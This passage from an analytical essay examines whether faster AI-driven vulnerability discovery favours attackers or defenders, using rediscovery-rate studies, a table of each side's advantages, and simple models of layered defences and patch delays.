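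If a program has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 10 at random, the two lists will usually have none in common, so the defender's fixes barely affect the attacker. If each side finds 900, the defender will have fixed about 90% of the attacker's list, but the attacker will still have about 90 usable flaws, up from about 10. Both sides would have to find 99.9% of the flaws to reduce the expected number of usable ones to one. In a program with only ten flaws, finding 90% is enough to reduce that number below one. Thorough searching therefore protects a small, carefully written program much sooner than a large, carelessly written one.

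Researchers tried to measure this overlap before AI could search code well. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-days and estimated that outsiders would discover about 5.7% of such a stockpile within a year. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in browsers and other widely used software and estimated that 15 to 20% were rediscovered within a year.

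The two estimates may both be right, because they measure different things. Herr and colleagues looked for flaws reported more than once in popular programs that many people were searching. The RAND researchers compared a secret collection of flaws with flaws that became public, so they could not count those that another secretive group had also found. The owners of a secret collection may also prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find.

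Faster searching could raise both figures a lot. If AI did ten years' worth of searching in one year, and the chance of rediscovery stayed the same for each year's worth, the 5.7% would rise to 44% and the 15 to 20% would rise to 80 to 89%. Attackers would then find it much harder to keep a useful flaw secret. But this calculation assumes that AI does the same searching faster, and a model that looks for different kinds of flaw might rediscover fewer of the old ones.

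Rediscovery helps defenders only if the second finder reports or fixes the flaw. If another criminal finds it, two groups can use it instead of one. A high rate of rediscovery therefore makes it more urgent for defenders to search first.

### Advantages that have little to do with finding flaws

All these models concern undiscovered flaws, but attackers often use stolen passwords or flaws that already have a fix. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected arguments about hacking in general from earlier research, nine for each side:

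| Defenders' advantages | Attackers' advantages |
|---|---|
| They design the network | They need only one success |
| They can recover from attacks | They choose whom to attack |
| They can watch their own network | They choose when to attack |
| They can supply it with local resources | They choose their goals |
| Attackers must get past every defence | Targets are easy to find |
| There are more defenders than attackers | Defence has to be reliable |
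| Attacking takes time | Defence involves more bureaucracy |
| Attacking risks escalation | Defenders repeat the same weaknesses |
| Attackers lack legitimacy | Weaknesses can affect whole systems |

Lohn thinks the subject is too varied for a single answer to whether AI will favour attackers or defenders, and calls his assessments preliminary. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) surveyed AI and security experts on the same question, and most expected AI to keep helping attackers more than defenders, though by a shrinking margin. Their informed opinion is useful, but they gave it before most of the contests described here.

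Speed affects only some of the items in the table. It weakens the advantage defenders get from attacks taking time, but it may also let defenders watch their networks more closely. Speed alone does not reduce bureaucracy or make a hasty repair reliable.

An attacker needs only one success, but that success requires getting past every layer of defence. Suppose a network has four layers and an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past each one. If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, a complete success takes 10,000 attempts on average. Adding a fifth layer raises this to 100,000, which cancels out a tenfold increase in the attacker's speed.

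If the attacker can stay past the layers it has already beaten and retry each new one separately, four layers take only about 40 tries and a fifth adds another ten. Extra speed then helps the attacker far more than an extra layer helps the defender. Both calculations assume that each layer needs a separate solution, but a stolen administrator's password might get past several at once.

### When speed alone would be decisive

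An equal increase in speed can change the winner if one side has a step that it can't speed up. Suppose an attacker needs 100 hours to find and exploit a flaw. The defender needs 20 hours to find and repair it and another 60 to test and install the repair, so the defender finishes 20 hours before the attacker.

If AI makes everything except the testing and installation ten times faster, the attacker finishes in 10 hours and the defender in 62. The attacker wins by more than two days, even though both sides have the same AI and the attacker has no more insight than before. In this example, the attacker takes the lead once both sides work about a third faster.

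If the defender could also test and install the repair ten times faster, it would finish in 8 hours and win again. A filter or a temporary shutdown could also protect the defender while it waited for the repair. Delays can also favour the defender, since an attacker may have to wait for a person to approve the next step or for an employee to open a message.

Speed alone is decisive only if the attacker already has enough insight to find and exploit the flaw, and failed attempts have few consequences for the attacker. The defender must also face a delay that it can neither shorten nor work around, and the attacker must be able to do serious damage during that delay. An online shop that installs updates once a month may meet all these conditions, but a browser maker that can test and distribute a fix within hours is much less likely to.

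Even against the online shop, the attacker's lead on a particular flaw ends when the shop installs the update, unless the attacker has already hidden another way in. To keep a lasting lead, the attacker would need a steady supply of new flaws to exploit before the fixes arrive. That supply depends on how many flaws the software has left, how quickly developers add more, and whether defenders' AI can find the same ones.
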